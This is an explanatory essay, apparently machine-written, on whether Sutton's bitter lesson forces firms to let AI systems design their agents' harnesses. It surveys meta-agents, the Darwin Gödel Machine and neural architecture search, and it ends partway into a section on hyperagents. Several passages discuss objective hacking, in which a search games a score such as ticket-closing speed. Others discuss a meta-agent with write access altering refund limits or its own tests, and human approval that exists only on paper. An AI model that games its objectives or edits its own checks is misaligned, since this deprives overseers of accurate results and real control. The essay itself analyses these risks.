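# Does the bitter lesson make it unavoidable for firms to let AI design their AI agents?

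## What does it mean to let AI design agents, and why might firms have no choice?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a company database, reads the results and continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. The system around the model needs a good deal of design, which people have mostly done by hand. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe this work as manual tuning that takes "substantial effort from both researchers and engineers", and propose that an AI system do it instead.

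Their proposal draws on the view, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. If that holds for agents, designs found by machine search will outperform those written by engineers, and a firm that insists on human designers will eventually sell a worse or more expensive product than its rivals. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that firms will have no choice but to let AI design their agents.

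### What an agent consists of

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to answer messages about late parcels and refunds. It starts by renting a *base model*, a trained language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The base model takes in text and returns text, so on its own it cannot look up an order, recall last week's complaint or issue a refund. For that the retailer needs a *harness*, which is the code, prompts, tools, memory and control flow around the base model. The two together make an *agent*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, writes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

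Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, split the harness into six parts. In the retailer's agent they might look like this:

- An observation interface turns the customer's message and the order record into text that the model can process.
- A context manager picks which earlier messages and which pages of the refund policy go into the model's limited input.
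- A control loop calls the model, runs whatever tool the model's output requests, feeds back the result, and stops when the ticket closes or after, say, twenty steps.
- An action interface offers three tools: look up an order, issue a refund, hand over to a member of staff.
- A state store keeps the history of the ticket.
- A verification and governance layer compares each refund with the price paid and holds anything above 200 dollars for a person to approve.

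Coding agents have the same anatomy. Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Harnesses differ enormously in size. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code, while mini-SWE-agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, gives the model a command line, a loop and limits on cost and steps. Something that small, little more than a loop in which the model calls a few basic tools, is a *minimal harness*. (Many writers say "scaffold" for harness. An "evaluation harness" is a different thing, a program that runs finished agents against test tasks.)

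A *meta-agent* is an AI system that writes or improves another agent's harness. The retailer might give a strong coding model the current harness, transcripts of conversations that went wrong and the test scores, and ask for a better version. Hu and colleagues used the term for the designing model in their Meta Agent Search method, which programs a series of new agents, building on an archive of earlier ones. *Harness evolution* is automated search that repeatedly edits a harness, tests it and keeps the better versions, without changing the model's weights. In *end-to-end training*, developers change the weights by training the model on whole agent tasks, so that it learns planning and tool use without anyone having to write them as code.

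### Five layers of design

"Design" covers decisions of quite different kinds, and a firm can hand over some of them and keep the rest.

| Layer | Question | In the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is the agent for? | Resolve complaints fairly and at low cost |
| Tests | What counts as success? | 300 past tickets, each with the outcome that staff thought right |
| Permissions | What may the agent touch? | Read orders, refund up to 200 dollars, no access to card numbers |
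| Architecture | Which components are there, and in what order do they run? | One model call drafts a reply, another checks it against the policy |
| Prompts and code | How exactly does each component work? | Wording of instructions, tool descriptions, retry logic |

Research on automated design has mostly handed AI the architecture, prompts and code. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) writes a deployed agent as h(x; M, T), where harness code h works on a task x with a language model M and a set of tools T. The search may change only h. The paper divides the available tasks into three sets. The optimizer gathers experience on a training set, a "gate" set determines whether it may keep a new version, and a set of *held-out tasks* is used only for reporting. Because the design process never saw the held-out tasks, a gain on them is evidence that the improvement generalises. *Transfer*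 further requires that a harness tuned on one benchmark or model also help on another.

Before the machine starts, researchers have chosen the model, the tools, the tests and the rule for acceptance. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) makes nearly the same division. Its optimizer could change both the runtime code and the prompts, but it treats the evaluator as separate. Hu and colleagues also separate out the evaluation function, the rule that scores each candidate, and note that it can cover cost, speed or safety as well as accuracy.

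The tests matter more than their place in the table suggests. If the retailer scores its agent by the share of tickets closed within an hour, a search may well find a harness that closes tickets without solving customers' problems. This is *objective hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting how it is measured rather than by doing the task better.

Permissions raise a different problem. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can write code for themselves as they work, but a larger, human-designed system still governs which code may run, persist or pass into later workflows. That separation can be hard to maintain in a code base. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, lists permissions, orchestration and evaluation as parts of the harness, and observes that these concerns now "collapse into one artifact a small team can change in an afternoon". A meta-agent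 with write access to the whole artifact could change the refund limit or the tests along with the prompts, unless engineers store the limit and tests where it cannot edit them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the choice of base model among the harness's settings, which would let the search change the model too.

### The benchmarks that recur

Comparisons between human and machine designs rely on benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Four of them come up repeatedly.

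- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and an agent solves one by changing the code so that tests it has not seen pass.
- Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks at a computer's command line, such as compiling code or training a model, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) notes that each comes with an instruction, a self-contained software environment, a test suite and a reference solution.
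- For GAIA, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning but have one short answer.
- For ALFWorld, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned household chores from a visual simulator, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, into matching text games.

The best known of these, SWE-bench Verified, has serious faults. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 problems make up about a sixth of the full set. For certain tasks, every frontier model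 that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement, so the models must have seen some of the material in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified* entry.

Contamination probably distorts a comparison of two harnesses around the same model less than a comparison of two models, because the model has memorised the same fixes in both cases. But a search over prompts could happen to find wording that brings those fixes out, which would make the machine-made design look better than it is.

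### Degrees of delegation

At the low end, a person designs the agent and an AI system writes the code. Further along, the AI system proposes designs and a person approves or rejects them. At the far end, the AI system designs and deploys agents without human approval.

Thoughtworks recommends the middle course, which is to "automate the proposal and keep the approval". It says any harness that improves itself must first have a way to measure improvement, a record that lets people attribute and review every change, and a quick way to undo a bad one.

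Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates how far AI automates tasks in AI research and development on a finer scale, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction and a person combines them. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, people are involved little or not at all. The three degrees of delegation correspond roughly to these levels. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its own research and development on Epoch's scale and put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, and none at level 5. Agent design is only part of that work, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much agent design Anthropic delegates to AI.

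People can also keep formal approval after they have lost real control. An engineer who approves two hundred changes a day without reading them is still logged as the person responsible. *Design authority* matters more than formal approval. It is the effective power to set an agent's goals, tests, permissions and structure, and to reject a proposed design.

A firm can give AI a different degree of control over each layer of an agent's design. The retailer could let a meta-agent rewrite prompts overnight without approval, review its changes to the architecture once a week, and never let it change the refund limit. Someone who says that firms must let AI design their agents may mean only the prompts, with a person approving the changes, or everything, including what the agent is allowed to do with customers' money. Evidence for the narrower claim does not establish the broader one.

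### The argument in five premises

1. In the long run, methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that people handcraft from their own knowledge.
2. Agent design is a case of this.
3. The winning method puts AI, and not people, in the designer's place.
4. The resulting lead in performance is large and lasting enough to displace firms that abstain.
5. No law or agreement removes the pressure.

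Therefore a firm that wants to stay in business must let AI design its agents.

Premises 1 to 3 are technical, and Hu and colleagues defend something close to all three. Their standard example comes from computer vision, where engineers once specified by hand which visual features a program should look for, until neural networks that learned their own features replaced those programs. They expect learned designs to replace hand-designed agents too. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that an automated search outperformed a hand-engineered agent on Terminal-Bench, and describes the result as part of "a recurring pattern in machine learning", though its experiments used only one coding agent as the designer. One can accept the first two premises and still doubt the present methods. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) also starts from the bitter lesson, but questions whether meta-agents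 learn effectively from the designs they have already found.

Premise 3 is a separate claim from the first two, because the bitter lesson could hold without a meta-agent replacing the human designer. One possibility is that end-to-end training may leave little harness for anyone to design. Another is that engineers could keep a simple handmade harness and rely on *test-time scaling*, which means raising scores by using more computation per task, for example by sampling many answers and taking a vote. One of the hand-designed baselines in Hu and colleagues' experiments works this way.

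Premise 4 is economic, so benchmark scores are little help in judging it. It depends on how much customers care about differences in performance and how fast a firm that falls behind can catch up. *Meta-Harness* reports that a search takes a few hours and produces readable strategies that also work with other models. That speed makes adoption tempting, but it also makes a lead hard to keep, because a firm that waited a year could run the same search in an afternoon.

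Premise 5 is a political claim about what legislatures, regulators, insurers and competitors acting together can bring about, and no experiment on harnesses can provide evidence for or against it.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If any premise is false, firms might still delegate for some other reason, but this argument would not show that they must.

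### Likely, profitable, unavoidable

People who disagree about the conclusion are often using different words for it. Calling delegation *likely* means predicting that most firms will let AI design their agents. They could do so because of convenience, fashion or a software supplier's default settings, without being forced to.

Whether letting AI design agents is profitable depends on the particular firm's costs and gains. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* writes the total cost of a machine-designed agent as a fixed cost of design plus a running cost for each example the agent handles. An automated design search therefore pays for itself only with enough volume. If the search costs a retailer 10,000 dollars and saves two cents on each conversation, the retailer breaks even after 500,000 conversations. A large shop may reach that number in months, while a small one may never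 reach it. The gains can be big. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), which uses a meta-agent to adapt harnesses to small, cheap language models, claims agents that are 90% cheaper. That is a strong reason to adopt the method, but a competitor with loyal customers, or one for whom agents are a minor expense, could survive without it.

*Unavoidable* is a much stronger claim. It means that a firm that doesn't let AI design its agents will fail or come close to failing, and that nobody can change the conditions that make it fail. It also matters whether the claim is about one firm or all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's position on a related question, a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Anthropic argues that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who leads, so it proposes a verifiable mechanism covering several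 laboratories in several countries. Applied to agent design, the same reasoning implies that a single firm may be unable to hold out, but that an industry with enforceable common rules would not be in the same position.

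## What does the bitter lesson say, and does it cover agent design?

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on 70 years of AI research, that general methods using computation ultimately beat handcrafted ones "by a large margin".

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which had fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed can improve a program mainly by writing in what people know about the problem. But soon after a typical research project ends, far more computation becomes available. Programs that can use it get better, while those that rely on handwritten knowledge barely improve.

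Sutton admits that researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but he argues that the two compete in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, they grow attached to their own approach, and handwritten knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. He gives four cases.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
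| Chess | Human understanding of the game's special structure | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Knowledge of the game, used to avoid searching | Search at scale, plus learning by self-play, some 20 years after chess |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, which won out in a competition in the 1970s, and later deep learning |
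| Computer vision | Hand-defined features such as edges | Neural networks that keep only convolution and certain invariances |

According to Sutton, the built-in knowledge in each case helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but later it stopped yielding improvements and even held the field back. The breakthrough came from an opposing approach that scaled up search (trying many possibilities and keeping the good ones) or learning (adjusting a program from data or experience). He names these as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

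The essay's second lesson is directly relevant to harnesses. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a program make its own discoveries. Many handmade harnesses have a planner, a critic and a memory module because their engineers think people work that way. Sutton warns against this habit of "building in how we think we think".

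### What the four cases had in common

Sutton does not list conditions under which the lesson holds, but his cases share at least three.

- **A cheap and trustworthy measure of success.** A chess program wins or it doesn't, and a computer can score thousands of games without asking anyone. In speech recognition, a program can compare a transcript with the words actually spoken.
- **A search that improves with more computation.** A chess program that looks further ahead generally plays better, so faster hardware turned into stronger play.
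- **Enough time.** Go fell two decades after chess, and statistical methods took over language processing gradually, over decades.

If a field lacks one of these, the history of chess and speech recognition is weak evidence about what will happen there.

### How the lesson reached agent design

Two months after Sutton's essay, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) extended the idea from AI programs to the process of making them. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, observed that machine learning researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they handcraft some components and let a learning algorithm combine them. Eventually, with enough data and computation, an algorithm learns the entire system. Clune expected the methods for building AI to follow the same pattern. Researchers would build an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for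 network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate training environments.

He had two main arguments besides the historical pattern. First, automated search had already produced the best network of the time on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that human researchers had spent years optimising for. Second, natural evolution, a very simple algorithm, had produced the human mind. This proves that such a process can work, although it used an enormous amount of computation.

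Clune's forecast was more cautious than many later uses of it. He thought architecture search would replace hand design over "years and decades", and that handmade systems would probably perform better and be more useful in the short to medium term. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

Five years later Hu and colleagues, including Clune, applied the argument to agents, citing both 2019 papers. They added that a harness is a program and a language such as Python can express any program, so a search over code could in theory find any possible harness. This guarantees that the search space contains the good designs, but it puts no limit on how long finding one would take.

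Their search also began with a good deal of human work. They gave the meta-agent a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, and usually a starting archive of agents that people had designed. They preferred code partly because language models can already program, a skill that comes largely from code and text that people wrote. The lesson's chess example is a much purer case of computation beating human knowledge than a meta-agent is.

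*SimpleEvol* (2026) applies the lesson to the search procedure itself. It concerns language models that write heuristics, which are rule-of-thumb procedures for hard problems. Researchers often use elaborate handmade rules to manage and combine a population of candidate heuristics. According to *SimpleEvol*, these rules do not reliably improve results, and improvements in the model carry over more directly when the loop is simpler. If so, the lesson counts against complicated handmade meta-agents as well as harnesses.

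Popular versions of the lesson go further than any of these papers. In the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the writer claims that handmade methods "always, eventually lose". He or she sees no reason to exempt AI research, but four cases can't support a rule with no exceptions.

### Does agent design meet the conditions?

How easily an agent's performance can be measured depends on its job. Coding agents come closest to chess, since a computer can run the tests that check a program. The retailer's agent is harder to measure because someone has to read the conversation to decide whether a refund was fair, and a customer who felt cheated may only show it by shopping elsewhere next year. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) points out that designers often have too little data to search over architectures in the settings where agents work,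 including healthcare. Designers commonly simulate the people involved instead, but simulated reactions may not match the range of real ones.

A measure can also be easy to apply but misleading. Clune calls a reward deceptive when following it leads a search away from the best solution. He argues that rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the oven came from work on radar. He worries less about modest goals, where the learner is already close to the skill it needs. Tuning a harness for a model that can nearly do the job is usually a modest goal in this sense, but inventing a new kind of agent is not.

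The evidence on computation is mixed. *ADIAS* (2026) compares automated design methods that differ in how much of the agent they may edit. One that edits only a text document of skills makes controlled improvements but cannot add a missing component, and it scores well below the rest. Freedom to rewrite all the code makes better designs possible, but *ADIAS* cautions that useful designs may be "extremely sparse" among arbitrary program changes when testing is limited. A chess engine evaluates a position in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a harness search has to run an agent through whole tasks, with a model call at every step, so the same growth in computation allows far fewer trials. *ADIAS* therefore tries to learn more from each trial by using a diagnostic agent to trace errors to their causes.

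Human-designed harnesses do seem to have room for improvement. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source harnesses on 300 software issues, all using the same model, GPT-4o. The best harness solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all of them. *ReCreate* concludes that human-designed harnesses cap performance. The gap of 37 issues between the best harness and the combined total probably overstates the effect of harness design. A language model's output varies from run to run, so five attempts with the best harness would probably also have solved more than 147. The figures also don't show that a search could find one harness with the strengths of all five.

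Agents built on language models are only a few years old, and the lesson's historical cases took decades. A firm choosing a harness is planning for the life of a product, and in the pattern Sutton describes, built-in knowledge helps over that kind of period. Agent design could move faster than chess or speech recognition did, since the search starts from models that can already program, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments on agents, not from Sutton's 2019 essay.

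Premise 2 of the argument, that agent design is a case of the bitter lesson, is plausible where tests are automatic and need few resources, as in much of coding. Agent design fits the lesson's pattern well there. It fits poorly where success depends on human judgement or shows up late, and the premise is unproven for that work.

### Brooks's reply: the ingenuity moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that people were still part of the process. Convolutional neural networks, the great success of computer vision, work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He argues that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training regime,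 and they put knowledge into the image labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to count the human work that disappeared but not the work that replaced it.

He wanted to compare methods by all the resources they use, including human ingenuity and energy. He was pessimistic about energy. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty, and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain needs 20.

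The hardware objection is the weaker one because Sutton's argument depends on the cost per unit of computation, which can keep falling for a while through cheaper or more specialised chips even if each chip improves slowly. Brooks anticipated specialised chips, but he counted them as another case of human design.

Brooks's point about convolution is harder to dismiss, though Sutton already concedes part of it in his essay by listing convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested reconciling the two views by encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this because a cat is still a cat in the corner of the picture, whereas a handwritten list of the edges that make up a cat would wrongly exclude some cats.

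The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a similar case. Researchers at Google designed it by hand and published it in 2017. It processes all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits chips that do many calculations at once, so developers could use far more computation. Sutton's later comments allow for designs like this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says the lesson doesn't rule out "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

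Applied to agents, Brooks's objection suggests that engineers who stop writing harness code will start writing tests, setting permissions and deciding what the search may change. The total amount of human work could still fall. A firm might need two people to write tests where it once needed twenty to build harnesses. The objection also leaves open whether AI will later take over the new tasks, since Brooks claims only that every solution "so far" has needed substantial human ingenuity.

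### Neural architecture search as a precedent

Researchers have already tried to automate the design of neural networks on a large scale. *Neural architecture search* automatically chooses how the parts of a network connect. It resembles agent design more than chess does, because it searches over designs and testing each one takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues modelled their own formulation partly on it. Early methods used thousands of GPU-days, each a day of work by a single graphics chip.

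Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of the success of neural architecture search came from sophisticated search methods. They picked architectures at random, trained each one briefly, dropped the weak ones and used the remaining computation on the rest. This did about as well as ENAS, a leading search method at the time. On a standard test of predicting the next word, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images to classify, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. A stronger method called DARTS still beat this baseline, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. When all the random candidates shared one set of weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed to test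 each one, random search set a new record for architecture search on the word-prediction task.

They also checked 12 papers that introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018. None was exactly reproducible, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or the record of later tuning.

Random search did so well largely because people had chosen what it could draw from. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes how researchers typically use knowledge from expert-designed architectures to define the search space. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) attaches the same caveat to the random-search results. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of about 1,000 papers, explains that the best of *k* random draws will, on average, fall in about the top 100/*k* per cent of the space. The best of a hundred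 draws will therefore be in about the top 1% on average, which is very good if the space is full of good designs. Random search can do badly in large spaces that people have engineered less carefully.

This suggests a test that also suits harness evolution. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing any new method with one random design and with the best of many. If the single random design already performs well, most of the credit belongs to the people who built the search space. Only the improvement over random search is due to the method.

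That margin is sometimes real. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used NASBench-101, a collection of architectures for which the best available score is known. Random search averaged 93.66% accuracy even after training 2,000 models, while the best possible was 94.18%. That gap of about half a percentage point was about twice the standard deviation of the random-search results. More recent results are also mixed. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary method each won three of six tasks within the same search space. By contrast, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that their AI system ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 architectures that beat the state of the art in linear attention, a variant of the transformer's central mechanism that needs less computation.

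Clune was right that search could beat human designers. As late as 2024, Hu and colleagues wrote that the best convolutional networks came from architecture search. But people invented both convolutional networks and the transformer, which became the dominant architecture for language models. Automated search did best at improving an existing family of designs. Xu and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because they applied their system to linear attention, which already existed.

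Agent research currently looks similar. *JIT-Agent* (2026) trains a model to write a new harness for each task, but it starts from 13 harnesses written by hand, and every new one must follow a fixed protocol with modules for memory, planning, action and the coordination of capabilities. If agent design follows the same course as architecture search, AI will produce the best version of each kind of harness while people continue to invent new kinds. It might not, partly because earlier search methods could only recombine the parts they were given, whereas a meta-agent that writes code can add new ones.

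### Are language models themselves a case of the lesson?

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of the bitter lesson, though many people cite it as a reason to build ever larger ones. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that language models clearly exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he calls language models a positive example because they scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, and also a negative one because the internet is finite and they will hit a limit.

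Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, thought a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added later. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge is possible in principle. But in his experience, researchers who do so get locked into it and lose to those with more scalable methods. He still left the outcome open at MIT in May 2026, saying "we just have to see" whether something will supersede language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

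Today's meta-agents are language models, so the dispute matters for agent design. If Sutton is right, their proposals rely on what human engineers have already published, and machine-made harnesses may plateau as handmade ones do. Patel's view implies that a meta-agent can start from that knowledge and go beyond it by testing its designs.

Patel also raised a case that the 2019 essay does not cover. He argued that handcrafting scales badly because human researchers are scarce. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, the supply of researchers will grow with computation, and it might make sense to have millions of them handcraft specialised solutions. A meta-agent that writes a separate harness for every customer is an early and modest version of this. Sutton was unconvinced. He replied that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing itself, had improved on its predecessor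 by dropping human knowledge, and he asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. That reply counts against meta-agents that rely on stored expertise, but much less against those that learn mainly from test results.

Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years.

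### A lesson about methods

Sutton's essay gives no timeline for when computation will win in a particular field. Researchers who bet on search in Go were eventually right, but about 20 years later than those who bet on it in chess. So a firm that fully accepts the lesson still can't tell from it whether machine-made harnesses will overtake its own next spring or in 2040.

Sutton also doesn't say who should run the winning method. He writes that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us", which leaves people in control of the methods. In all four of his cases, people chose the goal, set up the search or the training, and decided whether to use the result. An engineer who defines the tests, runs a harness search and rejects half of its proposals is following the lesson as faithfully as a firm that hands everything over to AI.

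Sutton's current project illustrates this. He is himself designing an agent architecture, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would set itself sub-problems, learn ways of solving them, and build a model of the world from the results. According to The Tech, he can't yet show large-scale examples because researchers haven't solved how to make networks learn continually without forgetting. But he thinks the core of such an agent might fit into about five pages of code. He is writing those pages with other people, and wants them to contain as little knowledge of the world as possible.

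## How does an AI system design an agent?

Most published systems design agents through harness evolution, in which a meta-agent proposes each edit based on earlier test results. The systems differ in how much of those results the meta-agent can read, which code it may change, and who decides which earlier version to build on. People still contribute a lot to all of them.

### The common loop

*Meta-Harness* writes the aim as a formula. Let M be the base model, H a harness, and x a task of the kind the agent will face. Running H with M on x produces a trajectory τ, which is the full record of prompts, tool calls and outputs. A reward function r(τ, x) scores the trajectory. The search looks for the harness with the highest expected score:

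H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)]

The expectation E averages over all tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the search uses a rough estimate, the average score on a limited set of search tasks. If a harness solves half of all tasks, its score on 100 search tasks will be off by five points or more about a third of the time. When a search picks the top scorer out of sixty candidates, the result therefore depends partly on luck.

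For the online retailer with the refund agent, the loop would run as follows.

1. **Start.** The archive D begins with one or more working harnesses. The retailer's engineers wrote these, or took them from an open-source project.
2. **Test.** A program runs each harness on the search tasks and saves its code, score and trajectories in D. People chose the 300 past tickets and decided which outcome was right for each.
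3. **Propose.** The meta-agent reads D and writes k new harnesses. People chose the model behind the meta-agent, wrote its instructions and decided which files it can open.
4. **Check.** A short script throws out candidates that crash or don't fit the required interface. People wrote the script and set up the sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty candidate can't issue real refunds.
5. **Store.** The program tests the surviving candidates and adds them to D with their results.
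6. **Repeat and return.** After N rounds the loop returns the best scorer, preferably after a final test on held-out tasks. People set N and the budget. They also decide what "best" means if one harness is slightly more accurate and another costs half as much.

Writing the meta-agent's instructions and choosing its search tasks take human skill. *Meta-Harness* says the quality of the instructions matters most to whether the loop works. Rewriting them improved the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates did. The paper recommends several short trial runs just to debug the instructions. It also recommends choosing search tasks that are hard for the starting harness, since otherwise there is little to improve.

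### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 was the meta-agent, and the agents it designed ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save money.

The archive usually started with five designs that people had published. One asks the model to reason step by step, another samples several such answers and combines them, and a third has several models debate. In each round, the meta-agent read the archive, described an idea for a new agent in words and then wrote it as a single Python function. It reviewed its proposal twice to check that the idea was new. If the code failed during testing, the meta-agent could try up to five times to fix it. The new agent and its score then went into the archive, even if the score was bad.

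Keeping weak designs was useful. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. The best agent generated several answers and improved them with feedback from simulated experts and a simulated human critic. The parts of that feedback system had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, but hadn't raised scores much at the time.

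In the paper's own tests, the discovered agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and by 14.4% on MGSM, a set of maths problems. Agents designed for one set of maths problems also beat the hand-designed ones on two other sets. However, the human designs were general reasoning patterns, not harnesses that a team had spent months tuning for those tests. The ARC experiment was small, with 20 puzzles for the search and 60 for the final test, all on grids of at most five by five cells.

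The meta-agent never changed. It could learn from a longer archive, but in round 25 it still used the instructions people had written before round 1.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The next step was to let the agent edit itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system changes its code and then checks its score on a coding benchmark.

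It starts with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a command line and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite a whole file. Each round then goes like this:

- A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few existing offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
- The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
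- The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
- The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A coding agent doesn't need a separate meta-agent to improve it, because changing an agent's code is a coding task. An agent that gets better at a coding benchmark should therefore also get better at improving itself.

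After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The evolved agents could view files by line and replace single passages. They also made several attempts at a task and used a second model call to pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues describe the SWE-bench agent as comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but behind the best proprietary agents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

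They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The scores below come from subsets of the two benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed meta-agent, as in Meta Agent Search | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the current best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
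| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive of earlier versions, one bad edit damages every later version, and the search makes little progress. Building only on the current best agent also lowers the SWE-bench score by about ten points. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the final winner's ancestors, in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only the best agent would have discarded that lineage. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the larger gaps.

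The evolved harnesses transferred to other models less consistently than the paper suggests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting harness. But the harness evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count both cases as improvements that generalise. However, the Polyglot harness raised o3-mini's own score by more than sixteen points and the other models' scores by just over one, which suggests that it mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

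They also warn that a loop rewarded only for benchmark scores could amplify faults the benchmark misses, which makes objective hacking possible.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two later variants of this method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are overall, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

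### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people still wrote the procedure that turned each agent's test results into an instruction about what to improve next, and the agent couldn't change that procedure. The method also depended on the benchmark being about code, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own program.

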